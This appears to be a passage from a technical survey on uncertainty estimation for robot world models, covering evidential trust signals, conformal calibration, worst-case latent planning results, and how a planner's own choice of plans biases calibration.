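Berger and colleagues also found that disagreement can fall after a rollout drifts back to familiar states, although the earlier error remains. Wen and colleagues designed their trust signal so that it can't recover in this way. Their model predicts each part of the next latent state as a choice among several classes, and it interprets the network's outputs as amounts of evidence for each class. If the total evidence is $S$, the doubt about the step is

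$$u = \frac{2}{2+S}$$

If the model were a table that counted transitions, $S$ would be the number of times the agent had taken that action in that state. Eight visits would give a doubt of 0.2, and none would give a doubt of 1. A neural network doesn't keep such counts, so training includes a penalty on evidence. The recorded transitions keep the evidence high where there are data, and the penalty should shrink it elsewhere.

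The trust in a rollout after $n$ steps is the product

$$C_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1-u_k}{1-0.01}$$

where 0.01 is the smallest doubt the method allows. If the first step has a doubt of 0.5 and all later steps look completely familiar, trust falls to about 0.51 and stays there. A planner can multiply each predicted reward by the trust at that step, so distant rewards count for less after a doubtful step.

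This doubt rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3 in the earlier DreamerV3 test with random actions, where a latent ensemble's disagreement barely changed. In a maze, Wen and colleagues opened a door to a room the agent had never seen. Across four kinds of world model, doubt distinguished images of the new room from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.96, compared with 0.33 to 0.83 for a latent ensemble. In one run through a repainted maze, an agent that turned back when doubt was high reached the goal in 190 steps instead of 362.

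A further test discarded the fifth of imagined steps with the lowest trust and measured how much the average error of the rest fell. Discarding the latest steps worked just as well, because errors usually grow during a rollout. But among steps at the same depth, discarding the least trusted still reduced the average error by up to 23%. Trust therefore contains some information about which rollouts are wrong, though much of its apparent success comes from tracking depth.

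The main weakness is that evidence measures experience rather than accuracy. A model that is too simple for a common situation can have plenty of evidence and still be wrong. Wen and colleagues derive a formula that calculates expected error from the doubt, but it assumes that the model's own probabilities are correct. A rollout from a familiar start can also remain trusted while its error grows, if no single step looks unfamiliar.

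### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration corrects the scale of an uncertainty estimate with a guarantee that holds however bad the model is. Engineers set aside $n$ recorded trajectories and give each a score, such as its largest ratio of error to spread. They sort the scores and set the threshold $q$ to the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. For a new trajectory,

$$P(\text{score} \le q) \ge 1-\alpha$$

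The proof assumes only that the new trajectory is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of all $n+1$ trajectories is equally probable. With 99 old trajectories and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold $q$ is the 90th smallest score. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Multiplying every spread by $q$ gives intervals that contain the whole new trajectory with at least 90% probability.

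Because the scores use real outcomes, the method corrects for shared errors that occur in the calibration data. If the spread is 30 times too small, $q$ will be larger. But the guarantee is an average over trajectories, so if 5% of the robot's drives cross an oily floor, the intervals could fail on all of those and still cover 90% of drives. A common multiplier also doesn't change the ranking of errors at any one horizon, and neither do the separate multipliers Singh fitted for each horizon.

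Methods can also use conformal thresholds without inheriting the conformal guarantee. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) learns a policy from recordings with an ensemble of value functions and no world model. Its calibration scores measure how inconsistent the value estimates of successive states are, given the reward between them. It divides the ensemble's disagreement by a quantile of these scores and makes the value estimates more conservative where the result is high. Upadhyay describes this as a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state. The scores can also be low when the ensemble consistently overestimates the values of a whole series of states.

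On nine standard datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2 points, compared with 81.6 for the method it modifies and 92.9 for a method with much larger ensembles. The evidence that calibration caused the gain is weaker. Removing calibration lowered the score on one hopper dataset from 59.3 to 16.1, but this was a single run, and the full method scored 101.6 on the same dataset in the main results. For each task, Upadhyay also had to choose the weight of a separate disagreement penalty.

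*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) combines conformal calibration with a worst-case search. The method needs only one latent world model, not an ensemble. The model predicts a distribution over the next latent state, and the method considers every distribution within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of that prediction. To set this limit, Seo and Bajcsy record the largest divergence in each held-out trajectory between the model's prediction and the latent state computed from the real image, then take a high quantile of these maxima. A second network searches the allowed distributions for the one that is worst for the robot, and a safety policy trains against these worst-case predictions. Another calibrated threshold excludes latent states that look unlike the training data.

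The first test of the method used a simulated car with two kinds of disturbance, for which the unsafe states could be computed exactly. The table shows the percentage of unsafe states that the method missed and the percentage of safe states that it labeled unsafe.

| Radius | Steering flips: missed | Steering flips: false alarms | Position shifts: missed | Position shifts: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
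| Half the calibrated radius | 13.6 | 1.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 |
| Calibrated | 4.6 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Twice the calibrated radius | 2.2 | 12.6 | 0.7 | 73.3 |

The calibrated radius gave a much better balance than the other two. This is good evidence that scale matters for worst-case planning.

The next test used a simulated robot arm that slides one block onto another, with friction and weight changing between trials. The arm failed in 54% of trials without a safety policy, 50% with a policy trained against the worst of several random predictions, and 19% with one trained against the worst case found by search. In another version, the physics never changed, so the uncertainty came only from the model and the limited camera view. The arm then failed in 56% of trials without a safety policy, 39% with one that relied on the model's ordinary predictions, and 18% with one trained against the worst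 case found by search. On a real arm serving fried eggs, the method reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

These are among the best results for worst-case planning with a latent model, but the set of alternatives still has gaps. Designing the search to avoid states absent from the training data prevented many false alarms, but the real robot may enter those states. Calibration also can't reveal errors about anything the encoder discards.

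### Calibration for a plan that the planner chose

Seo and Bajcsy assume that test trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. A planner can break this assumption even in a familiar environment, because it doesn't draw its plans at random.

Suppose engineers calibrate on random plans and find a margin that covers each plan's overestimate with 90% probability. In the earlier model, all plans are equally good, their errors are independent, and the planner picks the one that a single world model overrates most. The margin covers that plan only if it covers every plan the planner considered. The probability of this is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, with 10 plans and less than one in $10^{45}$ with 1,000. Real plans resemble one another and differ in value, so the real probability would be much less extreme, but selection still makes the chosen plan's score higher than a random plan's.

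One could instead choose a margin large enough to cover all 1,000 plans at once with 90% probability. The standard method divides the permitted 10% failure rate by the number of plans, which gives $\alpha=0.0001$ and requires at least 9,999 calibration plans. This also works only if the planner draws its candidates without using their predicted scores, which rules out PETS and gradient-based planners.

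A better option is to calibrate on chosen plans. Engineers would run the planner in many situations, carry out the plan it picks each time, and record how much the model overrated it. The next chosen plan is exchangeable with the earlier ones as long as the situations come from the same source and the planner stays the same. Subtracting one fixed margin from every plan's value doesn't change which plan is best, so the guarantee still holds. Subtracting a calibrated multiple of each plan's spread can change which plan is chosen, and the engineers would then have to calibrate again with the new planner. Collecting this data means carrying out overrated plans, which is harmless in a simulator but could break a real robot.
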